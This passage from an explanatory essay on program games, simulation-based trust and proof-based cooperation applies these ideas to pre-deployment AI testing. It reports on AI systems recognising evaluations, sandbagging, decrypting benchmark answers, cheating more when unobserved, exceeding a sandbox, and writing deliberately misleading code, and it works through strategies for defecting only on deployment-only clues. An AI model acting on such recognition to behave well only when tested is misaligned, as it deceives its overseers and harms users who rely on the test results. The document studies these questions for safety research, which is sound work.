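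This reasoning assumes that the agent has a definite probability of being real, and philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities when someone may face the same situation twice without remembering. Kovarik and colleagues show that most of the proposed methods agree in this case, because each pair of agents in the chain has seen a different number of simulations. One method gives a different answer, but it also gives strange answers elsewhere. If a fair coin decides whether an ordinary game lasts one round or two, this method implies that a player in the first round should put the chance of a second at 1/3.

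The bound also assumes that the clue appears independently at each level. Suppose instead that the device has a 90% chance of leaving the same mark on every simulation, and otherwise marks none. Player 1 can then submit an agent that defects whenever it finds no mark. If the simulations are marked, every simulated copy cooperates, and the real agent defects and gets 4. If they aren't, the innermost copy defects, the other player's agents retaliate, and player 1 usually gets 1. Player 1 averages about 3.7, the same as with a hit rate of 0.9 against a single run by FairBot.

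The simulations don't all have to be equally convincing. Suppose the outermost simulation is indistinguishable from reality and the deeper ones are obvious fakes. An agent that sees no sign of fakery knows that it is either real or one level down, and these are almost equally likely at p = 0.99. Defecting gains it 1 if it is real and loses it 2 if it is simulated, so it still does better to cooperate. An operator with limited resources should therefore put them into the outermost level.

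### Testing an AI before deployment

Like player 2, a company that tests an AI before releasing it runs the agent, watches what it does and trusts it if it behaves well. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) models this as an evaluation game. On each input, a coding assistant either complies by writing secure code or defects by writing code with a vulnerability. The company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it finds no defection, deploys it 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to defect once deployed.

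If a misaligned assistant defected 1% of the time, whether or not it was being tested, passing all 1,000 tests would cut the odds that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic misaligned assistant that can recognise every test will comply in all of them and defect afterwards, so the company learns nothing from the tests.

Suppose instead that the assistant can't tell tests from deployment and remembers nothing between inputs. It then has to defect with the same probability x on every input. In the simplest version, it gets 1 for each defection in deployment and nothing for complying or for failing the tests. Its expected payoff is

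10,000 × x(1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which is highest at x = 1/1,001. A misaligned assistant then has a 37% chance of passing undetected, and if it does, it introduces about 10 vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses.

Running more tests would hardly change the 37%. With N tests, the assistant's best choice is x = 1/(N + 1), and its chance of passing stays close to 1/e. Extra tests help by making the assistant defect less often. With 10,000 tests, it would introduce about one vulnerability instead of 10.

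The outcome also depends on how the assistant values complying. If a compliant use is worth even a thousandth as much to it as a defection, it does best by never defecting, because it has too much to lose by failing a test. If a compliant use is as bad for the assistant as a defection is good, it defects about half the time and is almost certain to fail a test.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) distinguishes two effects that tests can have on a misaligned agent. Tests discipline the agent if they make it behave well, and screen it out if they lead it to reveal itself. In the paper's model, a tester who commits in advance to a number of tests and a deployment rule can achieve either effect almost completely by running enough tests. Which effect is better depends on whether a misaligned agent would be willing to behave well often enough to be worth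 deploying.

The agent must forget whether it has acted in a simulation before (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*). An assistant that remembered 1,000 tests, and knew that there were only 1,000, would know that it had been deployed. Chen and colleagues find that a random number of tests can replace forgetting, but only if the tester can commit to the scheme. The scheme sometimes requires deploying an agent that is certain to misbehave if it is misaligned, and a tester who was free to reconsider would refuse to deploy it.

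Testing also deters misbehaviour only in the situations it covers. Tewolde and colleagues extend the model to several scenarios, such as an autonomous vehicle driving in a city, on a motorway and off-road. An agent may behave perfectly in one scenario, because it hopes to reach deployment, but misbehave in another.

An agent can behave differently during tests without reasoning about whether it is being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues describe an experiment in which digital organisms evolved. The researchers wanted to prevent fast replication, so they measured the replication rate during test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly at all other times.

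### A clue found only in deployment

Tests and deployment are rarely identical, so in one version of the evaluation game the assistant sometimes sees a clue that can occur only in a test or only in deployment. A misaligned assistant complies when it sees a test clue and defects when it sees a deployment clue. Its best choice without a clue is less obvious.

If clues are common in deployment, the assistant does best to defect only when it sees one. It then passes every test, and Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues conclude that testing is entirely uninformative in this case, however many tests the company runs. If clues are common in tests and rare in deployment, seeing no clue suggests that the assistant has been deployed. It may then defect without a clue, which gives the company a chance to catch it.

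The detection threshold gives the same result. An agent that waits for a clue found only in the real run treats every other run as a simulation. It never defects in a simulated run, so d = 1. Since 1ᵏ = 1, the right side of the condition is zero for any number of runs, and player 1 gains if the clue has any chance of appearing. If it appears in 1% of real runs, player 1 gets 3.01 against FairBot.

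The company with the coding assistant has more to lose. Suppose that clues never appear in tests but appear in 1% of deployments. If the assistant waits for a clue before defecting, it always passes the tests and introduces about 100 vulnerabilities, ten times as many as it would without clues. With the simple payoffs above, waiting is its best strategy as long as the clue appears in at least 1 in 1,001 deployments. More tests would lower that threshold, since they make it riskier to defect without a clue.

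Chen and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for agents that see only noisy signals about whether they are in a test. A tester who can commit to a testing scheme can still screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly. The two results are compatible if the noisy signals sometimes appear in tests too, because d is then below 1 and dᵏ falls towards zero as the number of runs grows.

This suggests that an operator who can't remove a clue from the real run could plant it in the simulation. Suppose the clue appears in a fraction r of real runs and a fraction s of simulated runs. An agent that defects when it sees the clue gains against FairBot only if r > 3(1 − ε)s. Planting the clue about a third as often as it appears in real runs is therefore enough to deter the agent, and with several independent simulated runs a lower rate would be enough. But the operator can plant only clues that it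 knows about and can fake.

### Randomness that the simulator can't predict

A simulation can fail to produce cooperation even if the agent can't tell whether it is being simulated. The trust game with Alice and Bobble assumed that a simulation shows Alice exactly what the AI will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. If the agent uses random numbers that the simulator can't predict, the simulator can learn only the probability of each action. Simulating a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors at random would show only that each has a probability of 1/3.

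In their example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If it cooperates, they split a profit of $40,000. If it defects, it takes the $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the robot's probability of cooperating before she decides.

Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but one that cooperates 99% of the time would serve him better, because Alice would still accept. The same reasoning applies at 98% and so on. At 85%, Alice only just recovers the $2,000 she paid for the simulation. But she has already spent that money when she sees the result, so she will accept any robot with a positive expected return. Bob can therefore go down to 100/120, or about 83%, where her expected gain is zero. Alice anticipates this and doesn't pay for the simulation. Without it Bob would defect, so she turns the offer down, and neither gains anything.

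Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation cannot make both players better off in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's choice before responding. They assume only that the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both players.

Simulation helps again if Alice has a good alternative to trusting the robot fully. Suppose she can secretly move the money to a safer place, where cooperation earns each of them $10,000 and the robot can steal only $25,000. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers this safer option, which earns Bob less. Bob therefore has a reason to lower cooperation no further than 88%, where Alice expects to gain about $5,900 before the fee. He sometimes submits a robot that always defects, but if the fee is low enough, both still profit on average. Simulation can also help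 when players need to coordinate as well as trust each other.

In the standard game, FairBot avoids Alice's problem, which is that her all-or-nothing decision allows Bob's robot to be slightly less cooperative without Bob losing anything. FairBot copies a random run, so it defects more often whenever its counterpart does. With ε = 0.05, a program that cooperates 90% of the time in both the simulated and real runs gives player 1 a payoff of only 2.815.

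In other games, copying a single run isn't enough. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 or keeps everything. If player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if the response is fair, player 2 can profit by being greedy with a small probability q. Player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which reaches 2.25 at q = 1/4, compared with 2 for always being fair. If player 1's program runs player 2's program twice with independent random numbers and requires a fair response both times, the payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q). This is below 2 for every positive q, so player 2 does best by always being fair. Repeated runs help here because their outcomes are independent, unlike those of runs that share a clue.

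### Three pirates

With three players, private randomness can defeat simulation in a way that more runs can't fix. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, they get 10 each.
- If anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets 0, unless two pirates have hired lawyers.
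- If two or more pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.
- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.

Any two pirates can limit the third to a payoff of 9 by both hiring lawyers. Full cooperation gives each pirate 10, which is more than 9, so programs with shared random numbers can sustain it.

Now suppose each program has only its own random numbers but otherwise works as before. Pirate 1 submits a program that looks at the number just after the first one below ε. It defects if this number is less than 3/4 and cooperates otherwise.

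A program that simulates pirate 1's program deletes numbers only from the front of the sequence, so the number that pirate 1's program reads never changes. In the simulations that pirate 2's program runs, pirate 1 therefore either defects at every time step or never does. The same is true for pirate 3's program, which uses different random numbers. Pirates 2 and 3 each detect a defection with probability 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 does in the real run. If they respond by hiring lawyers, they both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 gets about 10.66. Both are more than the 10 that pirate 1 gets from full cooperation, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. With shared random numbers, pirates 2 and 3 would detect a defection if and only if it happened, and could hire lawyers together.

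Cooper and colleagues prove that no cleverer simulation scheme would solve this. Their result covers all programs that use the others' code only by running it and that halt whatever the others output. Each such program has a time step, which is roughly the depth of the simulations it runs, and it can see only what the others do on earlier time steps. The argument for the pirates goes as follows:

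1. Let t be the highest time step that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds with probability at least 3/4. Suppose pirate 1 switches to a program that defects on time step t and above.
2. The others can't deter this by defecting, because pirate 1 would still get 14 at least three-quarters of the time, for an average of at least 10.5.
3. They could both hire lawyers. Pirate 1 gains 4 by defecting if pirate 2 doesn't notice, and loses 1 if both others hire lawyers. Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 2 must notice with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 2's program must therefore reach time step t + 1 or above with at least that probability.
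4. Pirate 2 could now defect on time step t + 1 and above. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's program would have to reach t + 2 or above with probability at least 3/4 to deter this. But t was the highest time step for which that was true.

So simulation without shared randomness can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can. This limit doesn't apply to the standard game, because each player's payoff is a sum of terms, each depending on one player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove that in all such games, simulation with private random numbers can sustain any feasible payoffs above the players' threat points. The game in which player 1 punishes whichever opponent defected first is also of this kind, and cooperation is an equilibrium in it if ε is below 1/6.

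### Is an indistinguishable simulation possible?

Shared random numbers solve the pirates' problem, but they don't help if an agent can recognise its sandbox. To prevent that, the simulation has to look like reality. Kovarik and colleagues consider the objections that such a simulation is impossible in principle and that it is impossible in practice.

The objection in principle is that a simulation can't reproduce consciousness, and an agent can tell whether it is conscious. Kovarik and colleagues reply that an AI agent runs on a computer whether or not it is being simulated, so if it receives the same bits, it can't tell the difference. They add that even if an AI that is conscious and human-level could always tell, this would rule out indistinguishable simulations only for that type of AI. Developers already test many simpler agents that can't tell a test from deployment.

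The reply works against the argument from consciousness, but it assumes that somebody can produce the right bits. Some information is easy to check but infeasible to fake without a secret or a huge amount of computing power. If such information is available in the real world but not in the sandbox, the agent has a clue found only in reality, and no number of simulated runs can outweigh it. Kovarik and colleagues would count this as a practical difficulty, since they classify even obstacles with deep theoretical causes that way.

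An operator can avoid this obstacle by limiting what the agent receives in the real run to what the sandbox can reproduce, instead of making the simulation more detailed. The agent then receives no such clue. The donation programs on Cecile's computer work this way. An agent limited like this can't do work that requires live information.

The practical objection is much stronger where the agent must deal with the outside world. A capable agent might expose the simulation with a randomly chosen experiment, and the operator would have to prepare for every experiment it could choose, since one good clue is enough. An operator could refuse to cooperate with an agent that visibly probes its surroundings, much as programs with shared random numbers punish a program for reading its private random numbers. That wouldn't help with clues that reach the agent without probing.

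Computer security has long faced the same contest. Antivirus companies set up decoy computers, called honeypots, to attract viruses. Viruses try to recognise and avoid the decoys, and the companies respond with more convincing ones. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues expect more capable AI to make it easier both to build realistic tests and to see through them, and they leave open which side will gain more. Some people believe developers will always be able to make tests realistic enough, which the 2025 paper regards as speculation about how future methods will perform on future systems. Others believe tests will stop working on superintelligent AI, and that improving them therefore creates a false sense of safety.

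Under these thresholds, a sandbox can work without being perfectly indistinguishable from reality. Against FairBot, the operator must ensure that no clue is more than about three times as likely in reality as in the sandbox. With 99 nested simulations on average, a clue can be up to 198 times as likely, if it appears independently at each level. Nesting offers no such margin when the operator reuses a single sandbox or when a clue never occurs in simulation.

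Kovarik and colleagues suggest asking, for each task, whether some agent is advanced enough to do it but simple enough to simulate without the agent being able to tell. Choosing whether to cooperate in the standard game requires only the other program's text, so an agent could do it on a sealed machine, but it could not negotiate with live counterparts or look up current prices there.

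## How well current AI systems recognise tests and read each other's code

An agent with hit rate d and false alarm rate f can exploit FairBot if (1 − f) > 3(1 − ε)(1 − d). The closest measurements of these rates come from AI safety testing, where researchers check whether language models can tell an evaluation from real use, an ability they call evaluation awareness.

### Sorting tests from real use

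In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well AI models recognise tests. They gave nine leading models transcripts from a set of 1,000, drawn from 61 sources, and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

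*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results and updates the benchmark. The set has 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and includes tests from recent system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models. After each transcript, the model answers up to five questions, such as whether the conversation probably came from a benchmark or from production. The share of "test" answers is the transcript's score. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

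| Models | AUROC, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | between 0.78 and 0.81 |

In the FairBot case with ε close to zero, an AUROC above 5/6 (about 0.833) is enough to show that an agent can gain, even without separate values for d and f. An agent that rates how test-like its situation seems can choose any cutoff, and each cutoff gives one pair of rates. AUROC is the area under the curve these pairs form when d is plotted against f. The agent gains if d > 2/3 + f/3. This boundary is a straight line rising from 2/3 to 1, so the area under it is 5/6. If the AUROC is larger than that, the curve must rise above the line somewhere, so at least one cutoff lets the agent gain.

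Two of the Anthropic models and the newer Google model score above 5/6, and OpenAI's newest is right at it. A lower score wouldn't make player 2 safe, because a model that is usually unsure could still wait for a rare but reliable clue.

### A published pair of error rates

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, report both rates for a single cutoff. They asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation, and averaged the answers. When they counted every transcript averaging above 0.95 as a test, they classified 90.0% of test transcripts and 91.8% of real ones correctly, so d = 0.9 and f = 0.082.

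Against a FairBot with ε = 0.05, the left side of the condition is 0.918 and the right side is 0.285, so an agent with these rates gains easily. It gets about 3.63 instead of 3, and player 2 gets about 0.34. Player 2 would need at least four simulated runs to deter it. In recursive joint simulation, player 2 would need p above about 0.82, or roughly five simulations for each real interaction. Both remedies assume that the agent's errors are independent.

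The rates probably overstate the judges' accuracy somewhat, because Biyani and colleagues chose the cutoff on the same transcripts that they used to calculate them. The judges also often rated real transcripts as likely tests. Real transcripts had an average score of 0.807, so at least 61% of them scored above 0.5. The judges could separate tests from real use only because tests scored even higher.

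Biyani and colleagues measured how easily models could recognise the team's tests, in which a coding agent is asked to shut down partway through a task. Tests built from two coding benchmarks averaged scores of 0.948 and 0.975. Tests built from recorded conversations between developers and a coding agent averaged 0.788, slightly below real use. Without the shutdown request, the same conversations averaged 0.430, so the request and the exchange that followed it accounted for nearly half of the 0.788.

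This is fairly good news for an operator who can build a sandbox from real material. In a program game, the operator also has less to insert, because the invitation to play and the counterpart's program appear in the real run too. Neither therefore reveals a simulation.

### From transcripts to a sandbox

Many of the clues that give away a safety test would be missing from a simulated run. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates clues in the task from clues in the environment. Many safety tests put a model in a high-stakes situation it would be unlikely to meet in real use, so the task itself is suspicious. In the standard game, the task is the same in the simulated and real runs, and only the environment can differ. Benchmark scores that mix the two kinds of clue may therefore overstate how well a model would do against FairBot.

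The wording of the question also matters. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two work-related benchmarks. It almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind them, but did so about nine times in ten when asked about the origin of the same transcripts. A model therefore doesn't have a single hit rate that an operator could put into the formula.

On the other hand, an agent in a sandbox can investigate in ways that a judge reading a finished transcript can't. It can run commands, look up facts and compare the answers with what it remembers, and it may notice things that the operator has no reason to check. Li and colleagues found that every judge rated real conversations as more real if a Claude model had written the assistant's side than if a GPT or Gemini model had. The difference remained after the researchers replaced up to nine of the last messages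 with new ones. An operator who invents an agent's past messages might leave a similar trace, even after the agent has added several of its own.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The AI Security Institute had deliberately given the sandbox real internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

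### Noticing without being asked

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility during a task. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Researchers can study unprompted recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of runs. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

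These rates are a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention tests less than 1% of the time. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

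Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. It also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in its system card for Mythos 5, though the model did not always put this awareness into words.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports an analysis in which an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the Mythos 5.2 figure in detail.

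All of these transcripts came from tests, so the 43% has no matching false alarm rate and can't show whether the model would gain against FairBot. A model that suspects tests indiscriminately might also score 43% without being able to tell tests from real use. According to cheema, the card doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on verbalised metagaming, OpenAI's term for a model reasoning in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI warns in the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

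### Acting on the recognition

An agent's ability to recognise a sandbox harms player 2 only if the agent acts on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that how well a model detects tests can be a poor guide to how much it changes its behaviour in them. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic describes the effects of test recognition on behaviour so far as only modest.

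A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the testers want. OpenAI gives the example of an evaluation in which the right behaviour is to refuse a dangerous instruction. The model may realise that it is in an alignment evaluation but conclude that the testers reward obedience. This mistake is less likely with FairBot, because anyone who reads its few lines of code can see that cooperating in the simulated run is rewarded.

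In some clear cases, a model's belief that it was being tested changed what it did. Kovařík and colleagues' paper on AI testing reproduces Claude 3.7's reasoning during a biology test. The model had read that a high score would prevent its deployment, and it planned to give some wrong answers. It then reconsidered because the situation seemed like a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes the opposite effect, in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

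*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the most direct measurement, from an experiment it describes as very tentative. The experiment used a coding task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

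Figures like these can go into the formula for FairBot, which depends only on how often the agent cooperates in each kind of run, not on what it believes. With ε = 0.05, an agent that defected as often as Fable 5.2 cheated, 7% of the time in a simulated run and 34% in the real one, would get about 3.14, slightly more than by always cooperating. An agent with Fable 5.1's rates would get about 2.06. This is only an illustration, because cheating on a coding task isn't the same as defecting against another player, and no sensible operator would label a sandbox.

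Player 2 might be able to interfere with the simulated copy's ability to recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. A player who has the counterpart's weights could try this on the copy, to make it act as it would in the real run. The player would have to be sure that the intervention hadn't also changed the copy's willingness to cooperate.

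### Predicting a program from its code

A language model can also read a program and predict what it will do, so the program has no simulated run to detect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* with 239 programs of 23 to 278 lines, each a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. They asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and ran the programs to get the correct answers.

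They tested the models on three versions of the code. The first was the original. The second had its comments removed and its strategies renamed, and in the third, every other name in the program was also replaced with a meaningless string. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models. All except o4-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, were told to think step by step.

| | Original names | Strategy names replaced | All names replaced |
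|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models lost only a few percentage points when the names and comments were removed, so they must have relied mostly on the logic of the code. Some models did much worse without the instruction to think step by step. Mistral Small fell from 79.7% to 40.2% on the code with its original names.

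The models were less accurate on the 85 programs that use random numbers. Some of these errors may be unavoidable. A program that defects at random in 5% of rounds has about a 60% chance of cooperating ten times in a row, so even a perfect reader couldn't be sure of the answer.

This accuracy could be enough to sustain cooperation in the standard game. Suppose player 2's program uses a model to predict whether player 1's program will cooperate or defect, and then makes the predicted move itself. Let a be the probability that the model predicts cooperation from a program that cooperates, and b the probability that it predicts cooperation from one that defects. Player 1 gets an average of 3a by cooperating and 3b + 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if a − b is more than 1/3. If the model is right 84% of the time about both kinds of program, player 1 averages 2.52 by cooperating and 1.48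 by defecting.

That margin is comfortable against programs that nobody designed to fool the model. But player 1 can search for a defecting program that the model misreads, and would gain from one that fooled it slightly more than half the time. The benchmark task is also easier than the game. In the benchmark, the program's opponent always cooperates, whereas player 2 needs to know how player 1's program responds to player 2's own program, which itself depends on a prediction about player 1's.

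### Ten rounds of exchanged code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, two copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, each described a strategy in words and then wrote it as a Python function. The two functions played ten moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a lone defector's payoff was 5 instead of 4. From the second round on, each model could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Each function also received the text of the opponent's current function. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing.

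They gave the models one of three instructions:

- Selfish agents were told only to maximise their score and defend it.
- Cooperative agents were told to maximise their score without deceiving or harming the opponent.
- Deceptive agents were told that they could mislead the opponent, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code that seemed designed to mislead. Selfish agents mixed defence and exploitation.

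The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, although they and the selfish agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones. All three types generally scored highest against a cooperative agent.

The programs used the opponent's current code most in the first round. After that, they relied increasingly on the record of past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. Because each program played ten moves, it could punish a defection on a later move and had less need to inspect the opponent's code. The standard game has only one move, which rules out such punishment, so these results are weak evidence about whether language models would find a program like FairBot.

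The same agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and can make each other lose points by taking the wrong colour. The programs they wrote for this game grew more complex over most of the experiment. One deceptive agent wrote a program that tried each of its possible moves, simulated the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result. But it simulated the opponent with a simple greedy rule instead of running the opponent's actual code.

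Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over regardless of the starting mix. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

### Writing a program in reply to another

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar idea in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* and credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with publishing first. When neural networks are trained to play together, each could in principle take its opponent's weights as input, but it could infer almost nothing about the opponent's behaviour from millions of raw numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore represent each player's strategy as readable source code and use a language model to interpret it.

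In their method, one player's program stays fixed while the language model writes a reply to it. The model then revises the reply using its payoffs and tests of whether the code runs properly. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid-world foraging task. Players in such games largely want the same outcome, so these results don't show that the programs would cooperate when they could gain by defecting.

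Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not test whether a player could recognise a simulated run, and their design gave players few clues. The functions that played the Prisoner's Dilemma received only the record of moves and the text of both programs, and the instructions prohibited importing anything else. An opponent could reproduce these inputs exactly in a simulation. The language model that wrote a function might be very good at spotting tests, but it takes no part in the run. It could still write a more cooperative program when the task looks like an experiment, but that wouldn't deceive an opponent who reads and runs the program submitted for the real game.

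## Proving what the other program will do

A programmer can probably mislead a language model into predicting that a defecting program will cooperate. It is harder to fool a proof checker. Each step of a formal proof follows by a fixed rule from axioms or earlier steps, so a simple program can check the whole proof. If the axioms are true, the conclusion is true, no matter who wrote the proof or how confusing the code looks.

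### The Löbian FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that base their actions on proofs. The simplest is the Löbian FairBot:

```
FairBot(counterpart):
    search for a proof that counterpart(FairBot) = Cooperate
    if there is one:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return Defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are texts, which can be coded as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program outputs.

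If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its counterpart cooperates too. The ε-grounded FairBot, by contrast, cooperates with DefectBot with a small probability ε, and DefectBot exploits it when it does.

Two Löbian FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is less obvious, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it might seem that both searches must fail and both programs defect. Andrew Critch, who wrote *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do. None of them gave the right answer for a valid reason at first, and neither did Critch.

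### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for the statement "PA has a proof of P". Anyone who trusts PA believes that □P → P, meaning that if P has a proof, then P is true. But PA itself can rarely prove this. Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

For example, let P be "0 = 1". Since P is false, □P → P means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove 0 = 1. Levine points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

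The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct S so that PA proves it equivalent to "□S → P". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so PA can also prove □S. Together, S and □S give P. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
2. By assumption, PA proves □P → P. Combining this with step 1, PA proves □S → P.
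3. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so PA has now proved S.
4. Because S has a proof, PA can prove □S. By step 2, it can then prove P.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose player 1 submits FairBot₁ and player 2 submits FairBot₂. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. PA can prove each of these lines:

1. **□A → B, and □B → A.** This follows from the code. If there is a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates, FairBot₂ finds it and cooperates, and the same holds the other way round.
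2. **(□A and □B) → (A and B).** This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. **□(A and B) → (□A and □B).** Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can easily turn it into a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. **□(A and B) → (A and B).** This chains line 3 to line 2.
5. **A and B.** Line 4 has the form □P → P, where P is "A and B", so Löb's theorem applies.

Both programs therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate. The argument requires only that each program cooperates if it finds a proof, so the two can differ in spacing, programming language and, within limits, formal system.

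The outcome depends on which action the program tries to prove. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider CupodBot, a mirror image of FairBot that defects if it finds a proof that its counterpart defects and otherwise cooperates. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with the two actions swapped, even though CupodBot sounds more forgiving than FairBot. Oesterheld explained to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic, so the action that the programs try to prove is the one they take.

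### Proofs of limited length

If no proof exists, an unlimited search never ends. Critch therefore studied a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. This program always stops, but the argument for cooperation might no longer work, because the proof it needs could be longer than k characters.

Critch solved this with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. PA can prove from the code that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. The bounded theorem then implies that p(k) is true for every k above some threshold. This works because k appears in the proof only as a number, which takes few digits to write, so the proof's length grows much more slowly than the limit.

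The two players can choose different limits, as long as both are large enough. Critch also extended the result to programs with different code, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds the proof and allows for longer proofs when its counterpart's code is longer.

How large k must be is still an open question, and Levine lists it among the problems for mathematicians. Trying every possible text would be infeasible anyway, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ texts of 100 characters. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove theorems about what these programs would do instead of running them.

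### PrudentBot

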